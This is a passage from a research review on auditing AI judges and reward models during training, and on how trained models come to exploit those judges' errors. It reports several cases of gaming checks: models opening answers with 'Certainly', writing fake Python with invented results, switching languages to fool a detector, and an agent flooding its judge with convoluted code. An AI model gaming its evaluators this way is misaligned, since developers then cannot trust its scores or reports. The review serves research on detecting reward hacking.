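Developers can measure disagreement among judges, but a wrong answer that every judge accepts will look like an easy case. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which reward models' estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to their errors.

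An auditor can also ask one judge the same question repeatedly. *JURIST* (2026) had judges try eight times to pick a program that passes its tests. A judge with 8 billion parameters succeeded all eight times on 66.7% of easy problems and 30.9% of hard ones, so consistency reflects difficulty. But a judge can be consistently wrong. A smaller judge succeeded about half the time on hard problems, yet its average inconsistency was only 0.284 on a scale from 0 (the same result every time) to 0.5 (an even split), so it must have been mostly right or mostly wrong on many of those problems.

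Checking time is easy to record, but people stop checking when they are convinced. Wen and colleagues' evaluators spent hardly any longer on the trained model's programs, although they misjudged many more of them. A program can calculate code complexity without consulting any judge, but the result can change when a model merely merges several functions into one. Code complexity also doesn't reveal simple mistakes, such as a wrong sum at the end of a clear solution.

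Perhaps the best way to measure how hard a question is to judge is to record, before training starts, how often judges err on other models' answers to it. This measure doesn't depend on the model's own answers, so if the model begins to write convoluted answers to easy questions, auditors will classify the effect as more convincing outputs. Auditors who use code complexity as the measure would classify the same change as a move toward harder cases. Auditors should therefore say which measure they used, and ideally show the split for more than one.

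### Checks before training

Developers can get some warnings before training begins. Luo and colleagues predicted whether a kind of failure would spread by applying their rule about average scores to the untrained robot's attempts. The prediction held in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made it before training. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But the auditor has to know in advance which kind of failure to look for.

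Developers can also learn from the direction of a judge's errors. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges of agents that operate computers. The judges accepted failed runs three times as often as they rejected successful ones, and this leniency increased on a harder set of tasks. They relied much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failures that ended with a claim of success. By the approval formula, leniency on hard tasks makes those tasks attractive to an agent that often fails.

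General accuracy is a poorer guide to whether a model is drifting. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measured how much reward models' accuracy changed when the researchers altered the inputs. The correlation between this change and the performance of agents trained on the reward models was only −0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, left out prompts with complex instructions because its reward model could not score them reliably. In a trial with one varied collection of prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The final run used simpler prompts and tracked scores on a separate set every five steps. Those scores also came from a reward model, so they could miss errors that it made on both sets.

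### Audits during training

According to *Checking the Checkers*, nearly all published error rates for automatic judges come from fixed sets of outputs, so they don't show what happens as a model changes. A few recent studies have checked the judge throughout training, with different results.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the judge gives credit for separate criteria, such as whether an answer mentions a particular fact. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria the model had newly earned credit for and calculated the share of that credit that three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With a weak training judge, the share rose on science questions as well as medical ones, from 63% to 75%. With a strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28% across both subjects, with no upward trend.

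The researchers also sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by the type of mistake the judge made, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one. The share of each type hardly changed during training, which is some evidence against drift toward one particular weakness in the judge, although the researchers did not sort the cases by difficulty.

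Developers could not have detected the drift from the weak judge's scores, which kept rising until about the end. But on a separate medical test, the model did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The researchers found a signal that doesn't require stronger judges. They had the model write answers while it could see the criteria, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without them. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. A warning signal can become less useful if developers use it as a training target.

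Developers also need to audit early. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the weakest judges' false positive rates rose halfway from their starting values to 100% after about 20 training steps. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge took about 90 steps to reach that point with the larger model, and never reached it in three of four runs with the smaller model.

That experiment also showed that the way answers are sampled can make a gain in accuracy misleading. By step 50, the larger model's accuracy under a mid-sized judge had risen by 23 points when the researchers sampled its answers with some randomness. When they took its most likely answer each time, accuracy had risen by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training had mostly increased how often the model gave the answers it was already most likely to give.

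Other audits found no growing exploitation. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is right. They checked its estimates against an answer key on 25,600 answers written during training, but did not use the key to set the reward. The estimates differed from the true success rates by about 7 percentage points on average, half the error of an ordinary judge built on the same model. The gap stayed stable, and the model improved as much as one trained on the answer key. But when they trained only on problems that the model had mostly failed, the judge's average estimate was 28%, while only 17% of answers were right.

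Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge. The run lasted only 100 steps, and the judge was about 15 times as large as the model it judged. The result shows that a strong judge can work for a short run, even though it is least reliable on hard problems.

*Checking the Checkers* also describes an experiment in which loose tests for computer programs inflated the reward. The amount of undeserved reward did not grow over 800 training steps, and accuracy on new problems was unaffected. An audit can therefore find many false positives even when the model isn't drifting toward them. Developers can't yet replace such audits by looking inside the model, since the probe that Wen and colleagues tried did little better than guessing.

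### An experiment to isolate the cause

An audit can show that a model's answers have become more complex and that its judge errs more often, but one may not have caused the other. To test this, researchers could train copies of a model with judges that make the same number of errors but in different situations.

Suppose the model can answer each question with a simple or a complex argument. It is right 60% of the time with either, and at first it uses each half the time. All three judges accept every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones overall.

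| Where the judge errs | Wrong answers accepted: simple / complex | Approval: simple / complex |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on complex arguments | 5% / 35% | 62% / 74% |
| Evenly | 20% / 20% | 68% / 68% |
| Mostly on simple arguments | 35% / 5% | 74% / 62% |

If the judge's errors drive the model's preferences, the first copy should learn to favour complex arguments, the second should show no preference, and the third should favour simple ones. If all three move toward complexity, something else about the training must favour it. A fourth copy, trained on gold labels, would show how the model changes when its judge makes no mistakes. To test whether a trained copy is aiming at its judge's errors, researchers could change only what it believes about the judge, as Højmark and colleagues did with their invented documents.

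If the copies show no preference, it may be because they rarely tried the rewarded behaviour. Lyu and colleagues decided not to train against one judge because they estimated that it would reward a fake answer less than once every five steps.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, came close to this design. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using an exact judge into which they built different errors:

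- **Random mistakes** slowed learning but hardly affected final accuracy.
- **Rejecting right answers in English** also slowed learning. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that confused the language detector.
- **Accepting answers close to the right one** stopped progress early. By about step 50, the judge accepted nearly every wrong answer.
- **Accepting any answer containing "Certainly"** taught the model to open with that word. It still reasoned mostly correctly, but its accuracy stalled.
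- **Accepting any answer containing "python"** taught the model to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. Its accuracy fell almost to zero.

The judge's overall error rate did not predict how much accuracy the models would lose. A judge that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate. Egashira and colleagues also tried using the exact judge for one step in every ten. This mostly restored accuracy where it had stalled, but in most cases the flawed judge's false positive rate still rose to 100%. The models had combined the rewarded habit with correct work, so developers who checked only accuracy would have missed the habit.

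This is strong evidence that the pattern of a judge's errors shapes what a model learns. It doesn't show that models prefer hard-to-judge work in general, because the main experiments tied the errors to words, formats and near misses. Models also don't learn to exploit every error built into a judge. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models exploited six of eight biases added to a judge, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. An AI auditor that did not know the judge's biases flagged all six runs in which a model exploited one.

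*Gaia2* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks in simulated environments, reports an accidental drift toward complexity. During training on search tasks, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the AI judge and led it to accept wrong results. Adding a check on style solved the problem, which suggests that the judge's weakness had caused it. But the researchers did not train a copy of the agent against a judge that erred on simple content. A person would also probably have noticed the stray code at once.
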